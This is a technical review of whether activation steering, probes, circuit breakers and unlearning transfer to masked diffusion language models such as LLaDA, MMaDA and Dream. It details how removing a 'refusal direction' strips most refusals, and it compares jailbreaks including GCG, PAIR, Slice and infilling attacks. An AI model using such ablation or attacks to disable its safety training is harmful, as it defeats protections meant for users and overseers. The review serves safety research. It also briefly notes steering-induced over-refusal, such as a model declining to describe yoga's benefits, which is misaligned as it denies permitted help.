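# Do Representation-Level Safety Interventions Transfer to Diffusion-Based Language Models?

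## How masked diffusion language models work and what a representation-level intervention is

A masked diffusion language model writes text by filling in blanks. It starts with a response of only mask symbols, predicts all the missing tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, keeps some of the predictions, and repeats until no masks remain. Most chatbots instead use autoregressive models, which write from left to right and predict each token only from the tokens before it.

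Many safety tools for language models are representation-level interventions, which read, change or train a model's internal activations (the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output). Filters, by contrast, only screen the text going in or coming out. Researchers developed most representation-level interventions on autoregressive models. Diffusion language models usually have the same architecture, the transformer, but generate text differently, so it is unclear which interventions still work on them.

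Autoregressive models still dominate in late 2026. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, calls modern language models autoregressive "by and large", and *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) starts from the same premise. But diffusion models are now commercial products. The start-up Inception announced Mercury 3 on 19 October 2026. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, rated it on par with low- and mid-tier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, reported a speed of over 1,000 tokens a second. According to Inception, the model is more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury (*Diffusion at Scale*), and thousands of developers have built with the earlier Mercury 2, which dozens of enterprises have put into production (*Introducing Mercury 2.5*).

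Research models have grown as well. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled diffusion language models to 100 billion parameters. In June 2026, Google announced DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model with text generation up to four times faster (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026, *DiffusionGemma*). It has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active at a time. Google made it by fine-tuning the autoregressive Gemma 4, using less than a tenth of that model's training tokens (Thakoor, 2026, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*). The safety experiments have mostly used smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

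### The training objective

An autoregressive model splits the probability of a text into a chain of next-token predictions:

$$P(a)=\prod_{k=1}^{L}P(a_k\mid a_{<k})$$

Here $a_k$ is the token at position $k$ of the text $a$, $a_{<k}$ is all the tokens before it, and $L$ is the length of the text. The transformer's attention layers, which move information between positions, enforce this order with a causal mask that stops each position from using information from later ones.

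Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, built a model called LLaDA without the causal mask. For each training text $a$, the procedure draws a masking level $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1. It then replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability $t$, independently of the others. The network receives the damaged text $\tilde a$ and predicts the originals. Training minimises the average, over texts, masking levels and random maskings, of

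$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k\ \text{masked}}\log\frac{1}{P(a_k\mid\tilde a)}$$

The loss sums cross-entropy over the masked positions only. Cross-entropy penalizes the model for giving the correct token a low probability.

The factor $1/t$ balances the masking levels. In a text of 100 tokens, a draw of $t=0.1$ masks about ten tokens and gives each a weight of 10, while a draw of $t=0.9$ masks about ninety and gives each a weight of about 1.1, so the total weight is roughly 100 in both cases. This weighting also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to real text. Older masked language models such as BERT mask a fixed share of tokens, and their loss does not guarantee such a bound.

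Fine-tuning on conversations uses the same loss, except that the prompt stays visible and only response tokens are masked. The visible fragments of a response therefore always come from the same response that the model has to complete. So unless the data include responses that mix harmful content with a refusal, the model never trains on completing a partly written harmful answer with a refusal.

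### How a response takes shape

Generation runs the masking process in reverse. The user chooses a response length and a number of denoising steps, each of which is one pass through the network. In a step from level $t$ down to level $s$, the network predicts every masked token. The sampler then remasks a share $s/t$ of those predictions and commits the rest, fixing them in place. In the textbook version, the sampler chooses which positions to remask at random. Nie and colleagues also use low-confidence remasking, which keeps the network's most probable predictions.

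Suppose the response has four tokens and the sampler takes four steps, so that $t$ falls from 1 to 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 and finally 0. In the first step it remasks three-quarters of four predictions and keeps one. In the second it remasks two-thirds of three predictions and again keeps one, and so on. With invented confidence values, a run might go like this:

| Step | Response going in | Top prediction at each masked position | Committed |
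|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ | I (0.90), can (0.60), not (0.50), help (0.70) | I |
| 2 | I ▢ ▢ ▢ | can (0.80), not (0.55), help (0.85) | help |
| 3 | I ▢ ▢ help | can (0.95), not (0.60) | can |
| 4 | I can ▢ help | not (0.65) | not |

The model fills in "not", the word that makes this answer a refusal, in the fourth and last step. If "gladly" had become more probable than "not" at that step, the same three committed tokens would have been part of a compliant answer. An autoregressive model would have had to choose between "not" and "gladly" before generating "help".

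With two steps instead of four, the sampler would commit two tokens per pass, predicting each without conditioning on the other. This makes generation faster but tends to lower its quality.

In this basic scheme, the sampler can remask only the tokens predicted in the current step. Once LLaDA commits a token, it stays unchanged to the end. Newer models add ways to revise text, and *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) treats this iterative refinement as one of the building blocks of recent open-source systems.

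Many samplers also divide the response into generation blocks and finish one before starting the next. In *MMaDA*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025) generated 1,024 tokens in blocks of 64, with two tokens at each of 512 steps. When they treated the whole response as a single block, a request for a detailed description of a painting produced one short sentence. Without blocks, the confidence rule fills the response with end-of-text tokens because the fine-tuning data contain so many of them. So in practice a diffusion model often writes its blocks from left to right, with free order only inside each block.

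### What changes for a safety tool

Under a causal mask, only the positions at the end of a prompt can carry information about all of it, so tools for autoregressive models usually read activations there. In a diffusion model, every position can draw on every other. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) tested this on refusal and found useful signals even in the formatting tokens that precede the user's request. Reading activations only at the end of the prompt may still work in a diffusion model, but there is no longer a principled reason to do so.

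The order of writing also matters, because a defence that concentrates on the first few words of an answer suits a model that always writes those words first. In the four-token example, such a defence would have protected "I", which does not determine what the rest of the answer says.

An autoregressive model normally computes the activations at each position once and stores them for reuse. LLaDA has to recompute them at every step, because a new token anywhere changes the activations everywhere. The four-token run above therefore produces sixteen response vectors per layer instead of four, and anyone using a tool has to specify a step as well as a layer and a position. In an autoregressive model, an edited activation can also stay in the store and influence later tokens directly. In LLaDA, only the text carries over between steps, so an edit at step 3 affects step 4 only if it changed which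 token the sampler committed.

Committed tokens persist and condition every later prediction on both sides of them. Lee, Han and Kim (2026) found in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* that most positions whose activations looked harmful at the moment of commitment still looked harmful many steps later. An early mistake in an autoregressive model also lingers, but it can only affect text to its right, and an attacker can only plant text before the part the model writes. With a diffusion model, an attacker can fix text on both sides of a gap and let the model fill it in, which is called an infilling attack.

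### Four kinds of intervention

Most of the tools act on the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every transformer layer updates by adding its output. $h_i^{(\ell)}$ denotes this vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$.

Steering changes the vector during generation. The usual recipe runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, say harmful and harmless requests, averages the activations for each set, and takes the normalised difference:

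$$v=\frac{\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}}{\lVert\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}\rVert}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream pushes the model towards the behaviour that the first set evokes. Removing the direction means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde h=h-\langle h,v\rangle\,v$$

If $h$ is $(3,4)$ and $v$ is $(1,0)$, removing the component of $h$ along $v$ leaves $(0,4)$. The second coordinate is unchanged, and the first no longer carries any information. According to Shnaidman and colleagues, Turner and colleagues showed in 2023 that a vector from a pair of prompts such as "love" and "hate" could shift the sentiment of an autoregressive model's text without retraining. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in autoregressive models, which suppressed refusals when removed and induced them when added.

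A probe reads the activations without changing them. It is typically a small classifier that computes $\sigma(w^\top h+b)$, which converts a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates into a probability. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers of this general type to predict from an autoregressive model's hidden activations whether a statement was true. A probe offers protection only when something acts on its output, for instance by stopping the response. A probe can also be accurate without revealing how the model works, since activations may contain information that later layers don't use.

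A third approach trains the model to change its own activations, so the change is stored in the weights and nothing extra has to run at inference. Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, train a model so that its activations on harmful content point away from their original direction, while its activations on ordinary content stay the same. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li and colleagues published the same year, pushes the activations on hazardous material towards a fixed random vector and also keeps the rest the same. Both methods aim to make the internal states that lead to harmful text unusable, however the request is worded. Both were demonstrated on autoregressive models, and neither appears to have a published test on a masked diffusion language model.

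Finally, unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model. It uses a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains what it should keep. The oldest method for autoregressive models, gradient ascent, increases the training loss on the forget set, making the correct answers less likely. Without a constraint, this wrecks the model's general ability, so a later method, gradient difference, adds normal training on the retain set. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (Garber and Tirer, 2026) lists half a dozen such methods, all designed for autoregressive models.

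Gradient ascent is a representation-level intervention only in a loose sense, because its loss is computed from output probabilities and the activations change as a by-product. RMU is both an unlearning method and a representation-level intervention. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes recent unlearning for language models as typically aligning or constraining internal representations. In both lines of work, it is hard to tell whether the content is gone or merely harder to reach.

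### Three senses of transfer

A claim that one of these tools transfers to diffusion models can mean at least three things. The method transfers if it works after someone fits a new vector or classifier to the new model's activations. The learned object transfers if the vector, feature or set of neurons from one model works when copied into another. The protection transfers if it holds on the new model when someone tries to undo it.

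A method for finding a refusal direction can work on a new model even if a direction taken from another model does not. Two networks that start from different random weights may both separate harmful from harmless requests along a single direction, but nothing makes their coordinates correspond. Shnaidman and colleagues observed roughly this pattern. The method worked when they refitted it on diffusion models, but a direction from LLaDA did not reliably work in the autoregressive Llama 3.

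An old vector might also keep working even if the recipe that produced it no longer does. A converted model, which is a diffusion model that starts from the weights of an autoregressive one, inherits the coordinates of that model's activation space, so the vector might still work there. The recipe might fail because it reads activations at the last prompt token. With bidirectional attention, that token is no longer the only one in the prompt that can attend to the whole prompt.

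Neither result shows whether a protection holds up. Ordinary prompts test only one way of reaching the content, and diffusion models add others through infilling and masking patterns. Garber and Tirer make this point about unlearning. An autoregressive objective acts on a single next-token probability, while a diffusion model makes predictions under a very large number of combinations of visible and masked tokens. Adapting the objective to diffusion means choosing some of those combinations, and forgotten content may remain recoverable through the others. Showing that a protection holds up would take a recovery test, which tries to bring the content back with altered inputs or further training.

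For refusal, success in the first sense can be a problem in the third. If a method finds a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, the method has transferred, but anyone who can edit the model's activations can also use it to disable the safety training.

### The models in the experiments

Of the four models that recur in the safety experiments, only LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained from scratch. Nie and colleagues trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned it on 4.5 million prompt-response pairs. They used no reinforcement learning, so any refusal behaviour in the instruction-following version comes from pre-training and supervised examples.

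Two of the other models, LLaDA 1.5 and MMaDA, start from the instruction-following LLaDA. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made LLaDA 1.5 by training that model further on 350,000 preference pairs, each consisting of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Yang and colleagues made MMaDA by extending the model to images, which it handles as sequences of discrete tokens, and training it to write out long chains of reasoning.

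Unlike LLaDA, Dream was built from an autoregressive model. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and continued training with a masked diffusion loss on 580 billion tokens. Qwen2.5 uses the activation at position $i$ to predict the token at position $i+1$, and they deliberately kept this shift in Dream. Conventional diffusion models instead predict each masked token at its own position. A tool that reads activations at a masked position therefore gets the model's prediction for that position in LLaDA, and for the next one in Dream.

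Because LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and MMaDA share a set of pre-trained weights, a finding that holds in all three is closer to one observation than to three independent ones. Agreement between LLaDA and Dream is stronger evidence about masked diffusion in general, although anything found in Dream could also be inherited from Qwen2.5.

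## The refusal direction in LLaDA and MMaDA

A chat model that declines harmful requests must distinguish them from ordinary ones in its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in the residual stream accounts for much of this distinction in each of 13 open autoregressive chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to describe the health benefits of yoga because the information could be dangerous.

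In December 2025, Shnaidman and colleagues tested whether masked diffusion models also have a refusal direction. They found one in LLaDA that works about as well as those in autoregressive models. Their evidence for MMaDA is much weaker, and their claim that the direction is specific to diffusion models goes beyond what they tested.

### Finding and removing a direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers between the user's request and the reply. For each layer and position, the usual steering recipe then gives a candidate direction $v$, which is the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one, scaled to length 1. If activations had only two coordinates and these averages were $(5,4)$ and $(2,0)$, the difference would be $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so $v=(0.6,0.8)$.

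Removing the refusal direction $v$ replaces each activation $h$ with $h-(h\cdot v)\,v$. For $h=(2,1)$ and $v=(0.6,0.8)$, the dot product $h\cdot v$ is $1.2+0.8=2$. Subtracting $2v=(1.2,1.6)$ from $h$ leaves $(0.8,-0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $v$. Both coordinates change because $v$ isn't parallel to either axis. A real refusal direction is spread over thousands of coordinates, so zeroing any one of them would not remove it.

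Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. They removed refusal by applying the subtraction at every layer and position, and induced it by adding the unnormalised difference at a single layer. After the removal, the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed close to the originals, although accuracy dropped on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

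Finding a single direction that works doesn't show that there are no others, because the recipe always produces one vector per layer and position. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Adding any of them made the model refuse more often, with nearly the same trade-off between harmful and harmless requests. But when they removed the direction for safety refusals, models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories.

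It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that it might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. According to the review of later work in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in 2025. They also found that some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

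### The test on diffusion models

Shnaidman and colleagues used LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and the version of MMaDA that Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned on long chains of reasoning. For each model, they collected activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, after discarding harmful prompts that the model didn't refuse. Each prompt needed only one pass through the model, with no masked response attached. They took the activations at the template tokens on both sides of the request. LLaDA has six of these tokens before the request and seven after it, which gives 416 candidate directions across its 32 layers.

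The direction was chosen from the candidates using a separate validation set of 32 harmful prompts. The final test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers ten categories of harm. During generation, the intervention subtracted the chosen direction at every layer, position and denoising step.

They measured the share of answers that contain one of 12 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and the share that Llama Guard 2, a classifier for harmful content, labels safe. Neither score is sufficient alone, since an answer can contain none of these phrases and still be harmless.

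| Model | Score | No intervention | Direction read after the request | Direction read before the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Keyword refusals | 97% | 0% | 4% |
| LLaDA | Judged safe | 99% | 16% | 19% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | Keyword refusals | 98% | 7% | 6% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | Judged safe | 100% | 19% | 20% |
| MMaDA | Keyword refusals | 26% | 16% | 12% |
| MMaDA | Judged safe | 50% | 31% | 25% |

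Removing the refusal direction has a very large effect on LLaDA, and only 16% of its answers remain safe. Shnaidman and colleagues also tried three attacks that do not edit the activations. GCG, which optimises a string of characters to append to the request, barely affected LLaDA, leaving refusals at 96%. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, reduced refusals to 34%, but 64% of the answers were still safe. Slice, which plants an agreeable opening in the response, eliminated keyword refusals, yet 57% of the answers were safe. Removing the direction left far fewer answers safe than Slice did, so it changes much more than the wording of the first few words.

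The unsafe answers were not always useful. In one published example, LLaDA-1.5 responds to a request about stealing medical records with advice on where to place a fire alarm. Shnaidman and colleagues report no test of general ability with the direction removed, so it is hard to say how much removing it damages the model. Unlike Arditi and colleagues, they chose the direction using a validation set with no harmless prompts, so the selection did not penalise a direction that also worsened ordinary answers.

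They report no comparison with a random direction either. Such a comparison can matter because removing any direction everywhere is a substantial intervention. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026), removing a random direction from RWKV-6, a recurrent language model, raised the attack success rate from 3% to 32%, while removing the refusal direction raised it to 55%.

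For LLaDA, however, the validation results partly fill the gap. Candidate directions from most layers and positions had little effect when subtracted in the same way, and the strong effects were concentrated in the middle-to-late layers at a few positions. The effects would not be so localised if removing any direction were enough to break refusal. LLaDA-1.5 shows nearly the same pattern, as expected from its shared weights.

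### Why MMaDA is weak evidence

Without any intervention, MMaDA gave keyword refusals to only 26 of the 100 requests, so there were few refusals to remove. Subtracting the direction reduced them to 16, a net change of ten answers. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The share of answers that Llama Guard classified as safe fell from 50% to 31%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

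PAIR and Slice, two attacks that don't change the model's activations, each left 29% of MMaDA's answers safe. That is slightly fewer than steering did with the direction selected on the validation set, and both attacks also produced fewer keyword refusals. Shnaidman and colleagues describe steering as substantially more effective than such attacks, which is true for the two LLaDA models but not for MMaDA.

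The validation results for MMaDA also lack the localised pattern seen in LLaDA, as safety was low for candidate directions from all over the network. This could mean that many directions control refusal in MMaDA, but the results would look the same if the model often gave unsafe answers whichever direction was removed.

MMaDA's refusal direction may also have been estimated from too few training prompts. If the model refused the harmful ones at the same rate as the test requests, only about 33 of 128 would have passed the filter, and the published description doesn't mention replacing the others. A direction estimated from so few examples would be noisier than LLaDA's.

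MMaDA probably lost much of its refusal behaviour during training. Yang and colleagues trained this version for 650,000 steps beyond the instruction-following LLaDA. They list web text, captioned images, general instructions and reasoning problems among the training data, but no safety examples. Other abilities seem to have suffered too. *Consolidating Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the same version solved 48% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, about 30% lower than LLaDA. It offers catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier learning, as one explanation, and this would also account for the missing refusals.

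A more informative test would use only requests that MMaDA refuses to begin with. At least ten of the 26 refusals in the existing test must have disappeared, which is some evidence that the direction has some effect. That isn't enough evidence to conclude that one direction governs refusal in MMaDA, so the strong evidence for diffusion models comes from LLaDA and its close relative.

### Where the direction can be read

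In an autoregressive model, a refusal direction can't be computed from the template tokens before the request. The causal mask prevents these tokens from attending to the request, so with a fixed template their activations are the same for every prompt, and the harmful and harmless averages are equal.

In LLaDA, directions read from those tokens worked almost as well as directions read from the end of the prompt, as the table shows. For all three models, a position after the request scored best on the validation set, but the differences on the test set were small, and in MMaDA the earlier position did slightly better.

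This is a real difference between the two kinds of model, but it concerns only where information about the request is available. It doesn't show that LLaDA uses that information differently when it refuses. It is also unclear whether the two positions yield the same direction. Shnaidman and colleagues describe an approximately one-dimensional subspace that governs refusal, but they don't report the angle between the vector from before the request and the one from after it. If the two pointed in quite different directions, LLaDA would look more like the autoregressive models in which several directions can control refusal.

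### When and where removal works

Shnaidman and colleagues also tried removing the direction from the instruction-following LLaDA in only some of the denoising steps. Removing it only in the first few steps of each block lowered safety the most, and each additional step had a smaller effect. Removing it only in the last few steps had little effect until the range was long enough to include fairly early steps. When they removed it at regular intervals, the first step of a block accounted for most of the effect.

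The first block mattered most. Intervening only in its early steps had about the same effect as intervening in the early steps of every block.

A simple explanation is that most of the tokens in a LLaDA block are fixed by its last steps, so changing the activations then can't undo a refusal that has already been written. The first block also contains the start of the answer, where refusals usually begin. The experiment therefore can't show whether early steps matter because they come first in time or because they write the beginning of the text. The two always coincide in autoregressive models, and they largely coincide in LLaDA because it generates blocks from left to right. Experiments that change the denoising order address this question more directly.

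Shnaidman and colleagues also varied where in the sequence they removed the direction. Removing it only at prompt positions clearly reduced refusals and safety scores, while removing it only at response positions changed almost nothing. Removing it at both had the strongest effect.

In the response-only condition, LLaDA still refuses after the direction is removed from every response position at every layer, so the positions where the model writes its refusal don't need to carry the direction. Perhaps the direction marks the request as harmful at the prompt positions, and the response positions receive that information through attention and represent it differently. That would fit the separation between recognising harm and refusing that Zhao and colleagues found in autoregressive models. The ablation doesn't test this idea directly, but "refusal direction" may be a slightly misleading name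 for what the recipe finds in LLaDA.

It is also too early to conclude that prompt positions dominate only in diffusion models. Arditi and colleagues removed their directions at all positions at once, so their main experiments include no comparable figure for autoregressive models. Those models also attend to the prompt as they write their responses, so the same split might appear in them.

The selected direction came from layer 23 of 32. Removing it in layers 1 to 16 had minimal effect, while removing it in layers 9 to 24 recovered most of the full effect. Removing it only in layers 25 to 32, or only in layer 23, was much less effective. A tool built on this direction would have to act across a broad range of middle and later layers, even though a single layer is enough to find it.

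### Copying the direction to another language

Shnaidman and colleagues next tested whether the direction transfers between languages. They removed the direction computed from English prompts while LLaDA responded to Chinese translations of the test requests. They also did the reverse, computing and selecting a direction on translated Chinese prompts and using it on the English test.

| Direction from | Requests in | Keyword refusals | Judged safe |
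|---|---|---|---|
| English | Chinese | 97% to 1% | 99% to 31% |
| Chinese | English | 86% to 3% | 100% to 9% |

Each language's refusal direction transfers strongly to the other language. On the English requests, the Chinese direction left fewer safe answers than the English direction (9% against 16%). The best positions and layers were also close in the two languages.

The starting values of 97% and 99% in the first row match LLaDA's scores on the English requests in the main experiment, so the two baselines may have been switched. The keyword score is also hard to interpret for any answers in Chinese, since all 12 stock phrases are in English. The conclusion still holds, because the safety scores fall by at least 68 points whichever baseline belongs to which row.

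This kind of transfer also occurs in autoregressive models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested such models in 14 languages. Directions from German, Chinese or Thai nearly eliminated refusals in every other language in which the models had been reliably safe. They attributed this to the refusal directions for different languages being approximately parallel in the models' activations.

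English and Chinese are also an easy pair for LLaDA, which saw a great deal of both in training. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the autoregressive tests to less common languages (Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik) and found that directions from languages with very weak safety training didn't reliably control refusal in any language. The English and Chinese result shows that LLaDA's direction is not tied to English wording, but it is still unknown whether the direction would work in a language that LLaDA barely knows.

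### Copying the direction to Llama 3

In the last copying test, Shnaidman and colleagues removed LLaDA's best direction from the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an autoregressive model of about the same size. Neither score changed measurably. They concluded that the direction reflects representations specific to masked diffusion models and to how safety information moves through them.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. LLaDA and Llama 3 were trained separately, so their coordinates need not correspond. Suppose a second toy model were the same as the first, except that its activation space was rotated by 90 degrees. The refusal direction $(0.6,0.8)$ would become $(-0.8,0.6)$. Removing the old direction from the second model would leave its refusal direction intact, even though both models represent refusal in the same way.

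Near misses of this kind are normal when there are more coordinates. Activations in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 coordinates, and two random directions in that space are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/64. Subtracting the component along one direction removes only about 1/4,096 of the component along the other. We should therefore expect a null result from copying a vector between unrelated coordinate systems, whether or not either model uses diffusion.

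Shnaidman and colleagues don't report copying a refusal direction directly between two separately trained autoregressive models, which would have been a natural control. If that had worked while the copy from LLaDA failed, the difference between architectures would be a plausible explanation. They also didn't fit a map between the two activation spaces before copying the direction from LLaDA. Bosco and Srinivasan showed that refusal directions can transfer between very different autoregressive architectures with such a map, though success varies widely between pairs of models in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026).

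Using almost the same method, Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The failed copy shows a practical limit on reusing an existing vector without refitting it, but it doesn't settle whether the two models represent refusal in similar ways.

### Can the direction strengthen refusal?

All of these experiments on diffusion models remove refusal. Shnaidman and colleagues show that LLaDA depends on the direction to refuse, but they did not test whether adding it would make LLaDA refuse more often. Arditi and colleagues tested both removing and adding the direction. Each needs its own test because a model could depend on the direction to refuse without refusing more often when more of it is added.

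Adding a direction also raises problems that removing it avoids. Removal can safely be repeated at every layer because subtracting the component along $v$ changes nothing once that component is zero, whereas repeated additions accumulate. Addition also requires choosing a strength, and too high a strength can make the text incoherent. In LLaDA, it would also require choosing which denoising steps to change, and the steps that matter most for removing refusal may not be the best ones for inducing it.

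Joad and colleagues found that increasing the steering strength in autoregressive models made them refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. The LLaDA experiments can't show whether the same happens in a diffusion model, because every request in the final test was harmful. Using steering as a defence in such a model would require testing it on harmless requests and checking whether the added refusals withstand attacks.

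## What survives when an autoregressive model is converted into a diffusion model

LLaDA's refusal direction had no effect in Llama 3, but those two models never shared a coordinate system. Dream was converted from Qwen2.5, so it started with the same neurons and coordinates. If a vector or set of neurons stops working when copied from Qwen2.5 to Dream, unrelated coordinates are not the obvious explanation. Converted models therefore offer the fairest test of whether a learned safety vector or set of neurons can transfer from an autoregressive model to a diffusion model.

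Studies of converted models suggest that much of the original model survives, including neurons involved in refusal. But conversion also changes a lot, especially the circuits for tasks that require planning ahead.

### How conversion works

Developers convert an autoregressive model by removing its causal mask and training it further with the masked diffusion loss. *Don't Retrain—Align* (Peng, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe in which the converted model's architecture differs from the original's only in the attention mask.

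Developers usually also keep the one-position shift that Dream has. In the half-finished response "I can ▢ help", the converted model predicts the missing word from its activation at "can", just as Qwen2.5 would. *UNIFUSION* (2026) treats the shifted next-token prediction as a first guess at the missing token, which further training adapts to diffusion. Without the shift, every position would have to switch to predicting a different token when conversion began.

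*Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (Qin, Abdelraheem et al., 2026) describes two branches that start from the Qwen2.5 base model. In one, ordinary instruction tuning produces the chat version of Qwen2.5. In the other, conversion produces the Dream base model, and separate instruction tuning then produces the chat version of Dream. Dream therefore never received Qwen2.5's chat training, so anything the two chat models share about refusal must come from what the Qwen2.5 base model already represented, or from two separate rounds of training that changed it in similar ways.

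Shared starting weights don't guarantee that a copy will work, either. Dream went through much more training after the split. The masked loss rewards neither keeping nor abandoning the old coordinates, so how far Dream drifted from them has to be measured.

### Which circuits change

A circuit is the set of connections inside a model that produces a particular behaviour. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared circuits in two pairs of base models with about 7 billion parameters: Qwen2.5 and Dream, and Llama 2 and its converted descendant DiffuLLaMA. They used four tasks:

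- **Names:** complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with "Mary".
- **Years:** name a year later than one in the prompt.
- **Countdown:** combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 6 × (8 − 4) to make 24.
- **Infilling:** supply a missing phrase between two pieces of text.

To sort the tasks, they measured how much the text to the right of a token helps to predict it:

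$$\Delta H=H(a_k\mid a_{<k})-H(a_k\mid a_{\neq k})$$

$H$ is the diffusion model's uncertainty about token $a_k$. The first term is conditioned on only the earlier tokens, and the second on all the other tokens. The difference was positive for Countdown and infilling, where later text helps, but not for names and years. The tasks split the same way in Dream and LLaDA.

To find a circuit, Kong and colleagues paired each example with an altered version that has a different correct answer, for instance by changing the year in the prompt. They then used a gradient-based method to estimate how much each connection contributes to the difference between the model's two outputs. They kept the 1,000 connections with the largest contributions in each model and computed the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of connections in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of 1,000 share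 $k$ connections, the overlap is $k/(2000-k)$.

They also computed the average layer of each circuit, weighted by contribution. The number of shared connections in this table follows from the overlap.

| Task | Overlap, Qwen2.5 and Dream | Shared connections | Average layer, Qwen2.5 to Dream | Overlap, Llama 2 and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, Llama 2 to DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.193 | about 324 | 17.5 to 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 to 19.8 |
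| Years | 0.290 | about 450 | 18.7 to 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 to 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | about 16 | 16.5 to 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 to 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.225 | about 367 | 13.7 to 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 to 3.9 |

On Countdown, Dream and Qwen2.5 share only about 16 of their 1,000 most important connections. This is more than chance, since a model of this size has very roughly a million connections and two random sets of 1,000 would share about one. But nearly all of the most important connections change, and the computation also moves from the middle of the network to the early layers.

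The change in depth is a better guide to reorganisation than the overlap. In the Qwen2.5 pair, infilling has a higher overlap than names, even though Kong and colleagues expected infilling to reorganise. In both pairs, however, Countdown and infilling move about 9 to 12 layers earlier, while names move slightly later. The overlap also depends on the method. When the names task was altered differently, the overlap between Qwen2.5 and Dream doubled to 0.390, but the names circuit still didn't move to earlier layers.

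Removal experiments showed that the models' accuracy depends on these circuits. On the names task, removing the connections that Qwen2.5 and Dream share cut accuracy to 28%, while removing the same number of unshared connections left it at 92%. On Countdown, removing the early-layer components reduced the diffusion model's accuracy from 91% to 35%, while control removals reduced it only to 89%.

The study compares the models in each pair only on problems that both solve. These make up about a fifth of the Countdown set, so the comparison leaves out the circuits behind Dream's additional successes. Kong and colleagues also attribute the changes to conversion as a whole, since the objective, the training data and the generation method all changed together. Isolating the effect of diffusion would require training Qwen2.5 further on Dream's data without changing the objective.

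Kong and colleagues also found that specialised components became less dominant. In the autoregressive models, a few components responded sharply to the right kind of token, such as a person's name. In the diffusion models, the same evidence was spread over more components. Refusal was not one of the four tasks, but if it changed in this way too, a safety tool that acts on a handful of components in Qwen2.5 might need to cover more of them in Dream.

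### Layer profiles

A coarser comparison makes Dream look much more like its parent. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each layer changes the activations in LLaDA, Qwen2.5 and Dream, using the cosine similarity between the activations before and after the layer. A value near 1 means that the layer barely changes their direction.

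In LLaDA, the similarity stays above 0.95 through roughly the first 13 layers. Qwen2.5 and Dream have no such plateau, and their profiles are very similar at every depth. Both also show a strong recency effect, with activations changing substantially from one token to the next, whereas in LLaDA the effect appears mainly in later layers.

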